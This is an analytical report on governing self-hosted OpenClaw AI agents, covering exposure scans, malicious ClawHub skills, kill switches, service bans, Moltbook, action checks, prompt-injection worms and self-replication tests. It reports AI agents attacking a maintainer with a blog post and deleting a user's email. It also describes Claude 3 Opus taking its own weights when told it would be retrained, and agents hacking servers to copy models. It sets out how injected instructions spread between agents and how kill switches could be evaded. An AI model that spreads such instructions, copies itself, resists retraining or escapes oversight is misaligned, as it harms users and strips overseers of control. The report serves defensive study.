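| Censys | 31 January | Titles of control pages | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Daily scan of port 18789 | Over 30,000 in total |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | Icons, certificates, domain names | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard | Later in February | Same approach | 135,000 |
| Simonovich | 25 February | Shodan search | Over 45,000 |
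| VentureBeat | 24 March | Live Censys search, query not given | About 500,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Censys search for OpenClaw on four ports | 63,070 |

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks by comparing its own figure with SecurityScorecard's 135,000, but the two figures come from different companies' scans. Censys's numbers rose from 21,639 to 63,070, although the January search covered only pages with the old names. The figure of 500,000 is eight times the CyberDesserts count from a week later, which used the same search engine. The CyberDesserts number is easier to trust because the company published its query and checked the scan dates.

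Estimates of how many owners had installed the fix differ just as much. SecurityScorecard found that 78% of exposed installations still showed one of the old names on 9 February, ten or eleven days after the fix. Those copies were probably all vulnerable. Yet it classed only 12,812 of the 40,214 exposed installations, or 32%, as open to remote takeover, and its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* put the share at 35.4%. The security researcher Maor Dayan, whose work Conscia cites, found 42,665 exposed installations and verified that 5,194 of them, or 12%, were vulnerable. That count is a minimum, because a test can fail on a vulnerable machine. The old names are better evidence of how many owners had not updated, and they suggest that a large majority had not done so within ten days.

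New users made the problem worse. SecurityScorecard usually finds the most exposed machines in its first scan for a flaw and fewer as owners install the fix, but with OpenClaw the number kept growing. Cruz found that installations under the name Moltbot were still increasing after the project had changed its name again, and could not explain why people were installing outdated versions, which could run without a password. The foundation could help by withdrawing old packages from npm, but that would not affect anyone who already had them.

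Attackers acted faster than owners. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on port 18789 and received the first probes within minutes, including attempts to make the gateway revert to its behaviour before the fix.

OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation claims 4.5 million new agents a week but doesn't explain how they were counted. If that figure is roughly right, the scans covered a small part of the population. That part was also unusual, since its owners had ignored the advice not to expose their gateways. More cautious owners may also update sooner. As CyberDesserts points out, when an owner closes the port, the agent disappears from the scans' count but keeps running.

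### The owners who never update

An example with invented numbers shows why the slowest owners matter most. Suppose 200,000 people run OpenClaw. Ten per cent never update, and every seven days half of the others who still have the old version install the new one. The share left unpatched after t days is:

unpatched share = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^(t ÷ 7)

After 7 days, 55% of the installations are still unpatched. After 30 days, about 15% are (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.051), or some 29,000 machines. After 90 days, the share is barely above 10%, or 20,000 machines, and almost all of them belong to people who will never update. More reminders would speed up the early decline but would not reduce the number of people who never update.

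The formula gives 43% after ten days, well below the 78% of exposed installations that still had an old name in February. Either the real owners were slower than these invented ones, or new users kept adding old copies.

Three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, hosted about half of the machines that CyberDesserts counted. CyberDesserts suspects that many operators of these machines missed warnings that appeared mainly in English. The hosting companies could do more about these machines than the foundation can, by passing on a warning and suspending the machines of operators who ignored it.

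### Malicious skills

The foundation has more direct control over ClawHub, because a skill reaches new users only while it is listed there. In early February 2026, the security firm Koi checked all 2,857 skills in the registry and found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of which it traced to a single campaign, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*. Many posed as tools for YouTube, finance or social media. VentureBeat puts Koi's total at 824 by mid-February. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports a larger number from 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill.

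ClawHub removed malicious skills as researchers reported them, but the attackers could upload them again under new names. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill disguised as the registry's own management tool. ClawHub took it down on 3 February, but a variant called clawdhub1 stayed available and gained nearly 100 installations. OpenClaw later arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to help check skills. This has not solved the problem. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills in June, including two that steal data from Macs.

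Removing a skill from ClawHub does not delete it from computers that already have it. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, explains that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority, so an installed skill can still use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts. Koi released a free scanner that compares installed skills with its list of malicious ones, but owners have to install it themselves, and nobody seems to have counted how many did. Deleting the skill may not be enough either. The owner has to change any passwords it has already sent away, and any other program it has installed can keep running without OpenClaw.

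### Compulsory updates

OpenClaw already has most of what it would need to update its users' agents automatically, but the updater is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*, once an operator turns it on, the gateway waits for current work to finish, counts down one minute and replaces itself. If the work is still going after 15 minutes, the update starts anyway. An administrator can postpone it once, by an hour. In a release from June 2026, the default settings made each machine wait six hours and then update at some point in the next twelve, so all machines with the updater on would have finished within about 18 hours.

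An operator can block automatic updates by turning off update checks, running the gateway directly in a terminal, or choosing a release channel that only announces new versions. An agent that can run any command could change the same settings. The foundation could remove these choices and turn the updater on for everyone, but that change would arrive in an update, so operators who never update would not receive it.

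Compulsory updates would help most with careless owners. Suppose that in the example above, 8 per cent of owners never update because of neglect and 2 per cent block updates on purpose. If everybody had a version with compulsory updates, the number left unpatched would fall from 20,000 to 4,000, but those 4,000 would include most of the operators who had something to hide.

Compulsory updates would also send every mistake to every machine at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. OpenClaw has had difficult releases too. The project's post "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week", listed on OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger* page, is about two versions from late April 2026. With optional updates, cautious owners can wait a week to see whether a new version causes problems for others.

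### A remote kill switch

A kill switch would require gateways to check regularly with a server run by the foundation and to stop if they received a signed order. It would not need the model provider's help, so it would also reach agents that use local models. It could take effect within a day if all gateways checked as often as some now check for updates.

The foundation does not know who runs which installation, so it could stop everyone on a certain version but not a single abusive operator. When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, a switch that worked by version would also have stopped thousands of harmless agents, unless each gateway had registered under an identifier that led to the agent's public accounts. Thieves and governments would want access to such a register.

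Whoever held the signing key could stop everyone's agents, including those that people rely on for work. That could be the foundation's board, a court with power over the board, or a thief. A rival company might pressure the foundation through its donors. OpenClaw promises its users "your agent, your machine, your rules", and many chose it because they did not want a company to have this power.

Operators would not have to accept a patch that made the gateway check with a server. The MIT licence allows anyone to publish a version without the check, so one programmer could remove it for everyone. Operators could also keep the official version and block the server's address, unless the gateway refused to run without a reply. But then an internet failure would also stop honest operators' agents, which would lead more of them to switch to the version without the check.

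Companies want a different kind of kill switch, one that lets them stop agents on their own machines. VentureBeat reports that a $25,000 offer on a criminal forum in February 2026 included a British chief executive's OpenClaw assistant, with its stored conversations and keys. The company's security team had no console for finding or stopping other installations on its network. A company-controlled switch would have let the team do both without giving anyone outside the company power over its agents. It would not have removed the intruder, who had full control of the executive's computer.

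A switch held by the foundation would be most useful when the operators themselves were victims, for example if an attacker were using a new flaw to take over thousands of gateways. Most of those operators would have no reason to remove the check, and a temporary stop would give them time to install a fix. An attacker who already controlled a gateway could disable the check there, so the foundation would have to act before the attack had spread far.

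## Blocking agents at websites and services

Neither the model providers nor the foundation can stop someone from running an agent with a local model and an old copy of OpenClaw. But the agent still needs other people's services to affect anyone beyond its own computer. For example, if it writes an insulting post, somebody has to host the post before the public can read it. The companies that run those services can block an agent without knowing which model or framework it uses, or who set it up.

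### What each service can take away

| Service | What the company can cut off | Usual grounds | What the operator needs to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host, such as GitHub | The account, automated access, a hosted blog | Any reason | A new email address, within minutes |
| Messaging app | The account or the bot's access token | Spam, reports from recipients, banned automation | A new token or phone number, within minutes or hours |
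| Email provider | The mailbox, or delivery to its own users | Spam, complaints | A new mailbox, within minutes |
| Payment firm | The card, the account, a single transfer | Suspected fraud, failed identity checks | Another firm's identity checks, often days |
| Hosting company | The rented server or the website | Abuse complaints, unpaid bills | Another host and a copy of the files, about an hour |
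| Domain registrar | The web address | Phishing, malware, false contact details, court orders | A new address, within minutes |

GitHub has the widest discretion, because its April 2026 terms of service let it suspend anyone immediately, with or without cause or notice. Software may not sign up by itself, but a person can set up a machine account for automated tasks only and is then responsible for what it does. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

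These terms give GitHub ample grounds to remove an agent like MJ Rathbun, but the agent's operator needs little to open another account. A free account requires a valid email address but not a real name. GitHub can enforce its limit of one machine account only if it can tell that two accounts have the same owner.

Closing an account also leaves some of its work online. GitHub deletes the account's own repositories within 90 days but keeps other people's forks of them and the account's contributions to other projects. In the matplotlib case, the agent's comment linking to its attack post could have stayed under the closed pull request until a maintainer deleted it, and anyone who had forked the blog would still have had the post.

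If someone misuses GitHub Actions, a service for running code automatically, GitHub can close the account or take a smaller step, such as ending the job, restricting the service or disabling the repository.

Messaging apps are a special case because operators use them to control their agents. If a messaging company had closed the account Summer Yue was using to send orders, her agent would have kept deleting email, and she would have lost one way of telling it to stop. WhatsApp and Signal also encrypt messages end to end, so they cannot read what an agent writes and depend on recipients' reports and on patterns such as a burst of messages to strangers.

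Email filters rely mainly on volume and complaints. Since 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to authenticate them and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. An agent that harasses one person with ten well-written emails stays far below the 5,000-message threshold.

Banks are harder to replace because they have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. If an operator loses their only card, payments for the model, the server and the web address may all fail. The operator can avoid banks by paying in cryptocurrency, but the issuer of a dollar-backed token such as USDC can freeze the tokens held at a particular wallet address.

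Registrars have narrower duties. Since April 2024, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, has required them to act on well-evidenced reports of phishing, malware and botnets, but its rules don't cover defamation or harassment. In any case, MJ Rathbun's blog used one of GitHub's addresses, so no registrar could have taken it down without affecting GitHub.

How much a suspension achieves depends on how long the service takes to notice the agent and how long the operator takes to return:

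share of time active = time to notice ÷ (time to notice + time to return)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site takes three days to close an abusive account and the operator opens another in ten minutes. The agent is then active 99.8% of the time. If the site closes each account in an hour, the agent is still active 86% of the time. If the site takes three days but the operator needs two weeks to pass an identity check for each new account, the figure falls to 18%. In this example, slowing the operator's return helps more than closing accounts faster, but honest new users have to pass the same check.

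A service that blocks abuse well may push it elsewhere. Krebs on Security quotes Amazon's account of an attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into network equipment. The attacker moved on to easier targets when they met stronger defences.

### Moltbook

The owner of Moltbook, a social network for agents, could block a very large number of them from the site. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports from the site's database that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, and people could post as agents by sending the site a simple web request. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that humans staged some of the site's most viral posts, including one in which an agent seemed to be rallying others to invent a secret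 language.

Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found only about 185,000 active agents.

Wiz could read the database because Moltbook had not set up rules about who could see what. The site sent the database's access key to every visitor's browser, which would have been safe if those rules had existed. With the key, anyone could read the login keys for all the agents' Moltbook accounts and post in their names. They could also read 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI API keys that a thief could have used to run a model at their owners' expense.

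Moltbook secured all the exposed data less than three hours after Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Outsiders could no longer read the agents' keys 83 minutes after the report, but they could still edit any post, and Wiz changed one to prove it. Moltbook blocked these edits at 00:44 and secured the last exposed data at 01:00. Until it blocked the edits, an attacker could have put instructions into posts for visiting agents to follow, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*.

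Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported on 11 March that Meta was buying Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta, which praised their "always-on directory" for connecting agents, according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026).

Moltbook was still running in October. By then it listed 2.92 million registered agents but had linked only 214,000 of them, or 7.3%, to a verified human, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) from the Brazilian magazine Exame. Owners create that link by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. Exame also sampled the site's posts and found that ten accounts had written 52% of those from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the site's first phase. Moltbook's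 public limit is one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day, but one account averaged 410 a day. Exame could not tell whether Moltbook had exempted the account or was not enforcing the limit.

Meta could close Moltbook at any time. The agents would lose a meeting place, and those that follow the site's advice to check in every 30 minutes would get an error. Their gateways would keep running, because Moltbook only receives text that a model has produced for the operator's own computer or server. MJ Rathbun had a Moltbook account, but closing the site on 10 February would not have affected its GitHub account or blog. Closing Moltbook could also destroy a useful record of the links between 214,000 agents and their owners, the kind of information that Shambaugh lacked.

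### Telling agents from people

Websites commonly try to tell agents from people by checking how fast a visitor clicks, how the mouse moves, what software the visitor's computer reports and whether its internet address belongs to a data centre. A self-hosted agent can use an ordinary browser over a home connection, so the last two checks may find nothing unusual. Captchas, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out, are also becoming less useful because current models can solve many of them.

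Moltbook tries to block people rather than agents. Its reverse captcha requires visitors to prove that they are machines, but Exame points out that a person can set up a program to solve the test and then publish whatever they want.

The operator could easily have removed some of the clues that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, noted that its code was clearly AI-generated and that its profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which OpenClaw users favour. Its steady activity day and night was better evidence, but a site can see that pattern only after many hours of activity, and the attack came early on.

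Other people tried to stop the agent by filling its GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to answer, according to readers commenting on The Shamblog. This could have worked only while the agent was using Claude. The phrase may also have affected the chatbots Shambaugh was using to research his case, which often broke off. He blamed their safety filters, but the readers thought the phrase was a more likely cause.

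Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that took shape in 2025, lets agents identify themselves to websites. Whoever runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one at a web address. The agent signs each request with the other key, which stays private, and the site uses the published key to check the signature. The signature also covers the site's name and an expiry time, so a thief who copies it cannot use it on another site or after it expires. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks these signatures, and OpenAI has used them for its ChatGPT agent.

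A site can identify the key holder from a valid signature, but it can't tell whether an unsigned request came from an agent or a person, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. A self-hosted agent can sign with its operator's key, but the site has no reason to trust a key it has never seen, and a banned operator can create a new one. Sites will therefore probably trust signatures from large companies and treat most other signed requests like unsigned ones. That would put harmless self-hosted agents at a disadvantage, such as one that fills in forms for someone who cannot use a mouse.

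Open-source projects have mostly relied on rules. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Such a ban depends on contributors being honest or on maintainers noticing when they aren't. At matplotlib, Shambaugh noticed, and enforcing the rule made him a target. The data-transfer program curl instead stopped paying for reports of security flaws in early 2026, after receiving many poor AI-written ones. This reduces the incentive to send bad reports without anyone having to detect agents, but people who find real flaws lose the money too.

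Stricter enforcement also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Indicator reported that Roelof Temmingh, who created the investigation tool Maltego, was adding links to a GitHub page of research tools when the page and his account disappeared from public view. In the Hacker News post *GitHub Banned All CI for Our (OSS) Org*, a maintainer complained that GitHub had cut off automated builds for an entire project because of outside contributors, but had some sympathy for GitHub's staff, who were dealing with a flood of spam from agent accounts.

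### Checking the action instead of the agent

A bank that checks each transfer carefully enough doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent requested it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Prescriptions for controlled drugs already work in a similar way. Nobody supervises the doctor's reasoning, but separate authorities must confirm that the patient record is verified, that the drug has been checked for dangerous interactions, and that the doctor's licence is valid.

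Under the proposal, an agent can plan freely but cannot carry out certain high-risk actions by itself. To release new software, for example, it first declares the release to a system called the hub. The hub replies with a random identifier for that request and a list of the confirmations the agent needs. The agent then collects them from independent services that run the tests, record the code reviews and scan for security flaws. Each service signs its confirmation together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can neither forge a confirmation nor reuse it for another request.

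The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. In the paper's example, the tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must have approved it, and no review comments or serious security flaws may remain open. If any requirement isn't met, the hub refuses the action. Otherwise it performs the action or gives the agent a permit for that action alone, and it records the decision in a log that others can verify.

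Requiring the same confirmations for every agent would reach agents that the other controls miss. An operator would not avoid them by switching to a local model, a false name or a new account. Some institutions already have similar requirements. European payment rules generally require customers to approve online payments with a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. Project owners on GitHub can require another person's approval before new code enters the main version, and some domain registries offer a lock that they lift only after an additional identity check.

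The confirmation has to come from something the agent can't control. If a bank texts a code to a customer whose OpenClaw agent can read their messages, the agent can approve its own payment. An agent with its owner's passwords can also avoid any check that applies only to agents, so the bank would have to apply the check to everyone. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that collecting several confirmations may be too burdensome for routine operations.

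An action check could have saved Yue's email. If her provider had required her approval on another device before any large deletion, the agent would have had to wait, even though it had lost her instruction. Matplotlib already had such a check, since a maintainer had to accept the agent's code before it could enter the project, and the check kept the code out. But the agent did its damage with a blog post, which anyone can publish without approval. Requiring independent confirmation for every blog post would have stopped it, but would also have burdened everyone else who writes online.

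The proposal has other weaknesses. An agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass the checks. The hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. Facts can also change between the check and the action. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept and worked through examples, but these are far from a trial in a bank or hospital.

Other proposals would spread oversight across many participants. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which programs, language models and human experts put down deposits and vote on whether an AI system's reasoning is sound. Honest auditors should make a profit and dishonest ones should lose money. The network is meant to prevent any single party from censoring it or shutting it down. In tests it was 72.4% accurate, which was better than the alternatives but still meant that more than a quarter of its judgements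 were wrong.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) starts from a problem close to the one Shambaugh raised, that no single party can impose rules on agents with many different owners. Its agents join an economy on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. Humans set the basic rules, and the agents vote on the working rules and put up stakes. Every agent can be traced to a human owner, who bears the consequences of its conduct. Software can automatically freeze suspicious work.

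TRUST and AgentCity can oversee only those who join them. TRUST's auditors need a record of the agent's reasoning, which the operator of a self-hosted agent can decline to provide. AgentCity can freeze an agent's work only within its own economy. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub depends on a bank or repository adopting it, but it then covers everyone who wants to use that service for the protected action, including operators who would not have joined voluntarily. A marketplace could give AgentCity similar reach by dealing only with AgentCity's members, although an agent it turned away could still act elsewhere, for example by publishing a blog post.

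## Agents and instructions that spread

The controls described so far work on one agent, operator or service at a time, so they work less well if a problem spreads. Instructions can pass between agents run by different operators, who may know nothing about them. An agent could also copy itself to other computers and pay for them with its own earnings, leaving no operator to contact.

### How instructions pass between agents

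A self-hosted agent may read messages, emails and web pages that other agents have written. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that on a network of agents, one bot's output becomes another bot's input. If that text contains a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted to manipulate an agent, the agent may follow it. If the instructions also tell the agent to pass them on, an agent that follows them will include them in its own messages to other agents. Security researchers call this a worm, after programs such as the Morris worm of 1988, which copied itself from computer to computer.

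Most prompt injections are not worms. The institute cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injections in Moltbook's first 72 hours, including some that could make an agent upvote a post or follow an account. To spread, an instruction also has to persist until the agent next interacts with another agent. In OpenClaw, it can be stored in the agent's workspace files.

A worm of this kind can spread without a software fault. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that such worms exploit the agent's ability to follow instructions, which is what makes agents useful, so no patch can remove the weakness. Defences make each step less likely to succeed, but some attempts still get through. Attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

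### The arithmetic of an epidemic

Whether instructions spread or die out depends on how many further agents each affected agent affects:

new cases per affected agent = agents reached × share that follow the instructions and pass them on

Suppose an instruction starts with one agent, each affected agent passes it to 20 others, and 8% of them comply. Each affected agent then causes an average of 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 new cases, and the tenth round alone adds about 110. If only 4% comply, each causes an average of 0.8, and the chain eventually stops after affecting an average of five agents, including the first.

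Protecting some of the agents has the same effect as lowering the compliance rate. If a share *v* of all agents ignores the instructions, each affected agent causes 1.6 × (1 − *v*) new cases. This falls to one when *v* is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.6 = 37.5%, so protecting more than that ends the spread, even if most agents are still vulnerable. A defence that fails some of the time can therefore be enough to stop it.

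These figures assume that all agents have similar numbers of contacts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that in networks with a few very well-connected members, the compliance rate needed for an epidemic falls towards zero. Suppose nine agents in ten have 10 contacts each and the tenth has 110. The average is still 20, but the busy agents account for 55% of all contacts and are more likely to be affected. The average affected agent then has 65 contacts and causes about 2.6 new cases even at 4% compliance. Protecting only the busy agents would cut this to about 0.2.

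*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) measured an average of 4.2 connections per agent on Moltbook. At that average, about 24% of agents would have to comply for instructions to keep spreading. This estimate may understate the danger, because any agent can read posts by agents it has never dealt with.

### Tests on isolated networks

Two research groups measured in 2026 how often agents comply with such instructions. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. They planted instructions in one agent, which then tried to persuade another to adopt them. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on during routine conversation. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84%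 for MiniMax-M2.5.

The affected agent could try each target up to three times, which raised the success rate with DeepSeek V3.2 from 54% on the first attempt to 78%. In the 90 trials that followed agents through five restarts, no agent removed the instructions on its own. When agents had to repeat the instructions in their own messages, the chains averaged only three of a possible five steps because the wording grew vaguer each time.

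Zhang and colleagues then used the results to project the spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. With five contacts per round, each affected agent would cause between 2.0 and 4.2 new cases. If owners cleaned 5% of affected agents in each round, about 95% of all agents would end up affected even with Kimi K2.5, the most resistant model. If owners cleaned half in each round, between 37% and 58% would end up affected, depending on the model.

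The projection assumes that every agent can influence five contacts, but many agents accept messages only from their operators. It also assumes that a cleaned agent is immediately vulnerable again, though an owner who had just removed a worm might turn on OpenClaw's sandbox, which stopped the attack completely in the tests. However, none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on.

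In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents spread by persuading one another. They used another AI model to write and repeatedly improve the persuasive texts. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, one of them with secret instructions to promote an ideology. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread among agents using any of several models. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

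Another experiment was closer to a network of strangers. Agents with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md met in pairs and forgot the conversation afterwards, keeping only their files. The instructions told them to do things such as advertise a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files. Agents that had saved the instructions in SOUL.md passed them on in 55% of their meetings. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved them in another file, mostly because they never brought them up. At 55%, the instructions would keep spreading if each agent met only two others.

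Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the instructions even when the researchers had put them in its SOUL.md, and warned the other agent about them. GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so greater capability alone was not enough. Agents that had work to do spread the instructions less, often because they got distracted and forgot.

The most effective protection was a short paragraph in SOUL.md warning about instructions that ask to be passed on, which stopped the spread completely. The researchers then tried to develop texts that would overcome the warning with Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 texts spread beyond a single agent. A more skilled attacker might succeed where their automated method failed, but the warning takes almost no effort to add.

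### Evidence from outside the laboratory

No one seems to have documented instructions spreading widely from agent to agent outside a laboratory. The best evidence comes from Moltbook, where Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts, running to 18 March 2026, and found about 2,000 that tried to make other agents spread something. Only about 400 accounts wrote them.

Some of these attempts looked successful at first. One post asked agents to write in a particular forum and to repeat the invitation in all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted in sync, probably run by one person, wrote most of the messages that followed. Some other agents responded, but the activity died out soon after those accounts stopped, so there was no sign that the responders had recruited anyone else.

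Crustafarianism, a joke religion for agents, came closest to an exception. Posts about it continued a little longer after its main promoter slowed down. But it had also become popular with people online, and some owners may have introduced their agents to it. Fewer than ten posts by other agents included the instructions for installing it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built their own copy of Moltbook, where the same methods failed to produce a text that spread. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instructions. An attacker may not need a worm on such a site, since one person with many accounts can flood it with posts.

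This evidence doesn't cover private channels such as email and group chats, where a worm would be harder to observe. It also ends in March, so it can't rule out a later case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July exchanged messages with one another, but they were all part of one company's test, so the attack doesn't show instructions spreading between different people's agents.

### Who could stop a spreading instruction

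Each operator can clean their own agent, but a cleaned agent can pick up the instructions again from one that is still affected. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a large share of agents is affected, most of them might have to be reset at once. Protecting agents works better than cleaning them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each affected agent leads to 2.0 to 4.2 new cases, which implies that between 50% and 76% of agents would need protection to stop the spread.

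The OpenClaw Foundation could add a warning to the default SOUL.md, which would protect new users, but existing users would need an update. If they installed it as slowly as the owners of exposed installations installed the January security fix, too few would have the warning after ten days to stop the worm in Zhang and colleagues' projection.

Model providers could act faster by refusing prompts that contain a known worm. Worms are easiest to recognise when agents copy them word for word, and the texts that lasted longest in the laboratory depended on exact copying. If agents rewrite the instructions, a provider can't search for a fixed phrase, but the instructions also tend to become less effective. Providers couldn't block worms in agents that use local models, but the websites and messaging services that carry those agents' posts could run the same search.

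### Agents that copy themselves

If an agent uses a commercial model, its files and an API key are enough to start a copy on another computer, but both agents depend on the same provider. An agent that uses an open-weight model can copy the model too, in which case no model provider can cut off the copy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the skills an agent would need to copy itself. Its 2025 test, RepliBench, covers obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, installing the model on a new computer and keeping it running there. On 15 of the test's 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the success rates AISI measured rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.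 AISI saw no model try to copy itself unprompted.

These were controlled tests of separate skills. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade therefore tested the whole process in May 2026. They told each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy an open-weight model and the agent software onto it, and start the model there.

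| Model that did the copying | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model, because their own weights stay on their companies' servers. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, and in one run it passed through four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers gave only the initial order, and each copy then attacked the next machine. They ended the run after the third copy.

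Copying would be harder in real conditions. Each test server had one simple weakness, none of the usual defences, and a stored login that gave access to the whole machine. The researchers also gave the agents the server's address. Outside the test, an agent would have to find vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors, which Air and colleagues consider the main obstacle. They did not test this step. The Qwen run used processors with 80 GB of memory, so it doesn't show that the same copying would work between home computers. However, stronger models have come out since May, and they would probably do better on the same test.

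An agent's ability to copy itself is also weak evidence of whether it would try. In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In staged situations, it then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. An operator who wants copies can order an agent to make them, so a model's lack of initiative protects mainly against accidents.

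Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic no longer counts it among the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

### What a rogue population would need

A few copies on hacked servers could disappear as soon as the servers' owners noticed them. In November 2024, METR examined what it would take for agents outside anyone's control to become a large, lasting population. They would need a model that had left its developer's control through release, theft or escape. They would then have to earn money, buy or rent computing power for more copies, and avoid being shut down.

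METR expected resistance at each stage but no decisive barrier. Agents earning money through fraud would compete with human criminals, but METR calculated that 5% of the market for business email scams would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Sellers of computing power might check their customers' identities, but METR thought capable agents could get round basic checks or buy ordinary gaming graphics cards. Authorities would search for the computers, but METR, after talking to experts, concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of them.

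The analysis covers agents that can do all these things well. The open-weight models of 2026 meet the first condition. The Palisade tests suggest some progress on getting computing power, though the agents got it by breaking into servers prepared for the tests. The tests did not require the agents to earn money or to keep running while someone searched for them.

### Agents that pay for themselves

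Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an agent that could run without an operator. Such an agent acquires and spends its own resources to keep itself running, and it plans and acts online without continued human involvement. It can also move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and it can change its methods when conditions change.

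One paper describes four levels of agent autonomy. At level 1, an operator supplies the accounts, computer and money, and can end the agent by stopping its process or cancelling its credentials. A level 2 agent earns at least as much as it spends, but a hosting company can still stop it by shutting down the machine. At level 3, the agent sets up copies of itself elsewhere, and at level 4 it also adapts when websites or markets change to its disadvantage.

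An agent reaches level 3 when its copies start faster than others can remove them. As in an epidemic, growth depends on how many new copies each one starts, which equals its lifetime divided by the time it needs to start another. If each copy starts another every eight days and hosting companies find and remove it after ten, it starts an average of 1.25 more and the population grows. If they remove it after six days, the average falls to 0.75 and the population dies out. Hosting companies could therefore end the spread without finding all the copies at once.

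Qu and colleagues call such agents a near-term possibility, but list several gaps. In an October 2025 test of freelance jobs, leading agents completed only 2.5% to a professional standard, though newer models have probably improved on that. Few tests compare what an agent earns with what it costs, and small mistakes accumulate over long tasks. Agents that rewrite their own methods can also lose abilities.

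The paper's own examples suggest that the margin could be narrow. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. One developer reported that his agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. An agent with those costs and earnings would have $32 left for its server, tools and failed attempts. Both figures come from people with an interest in them, and one good week doesn't establish a steady income.

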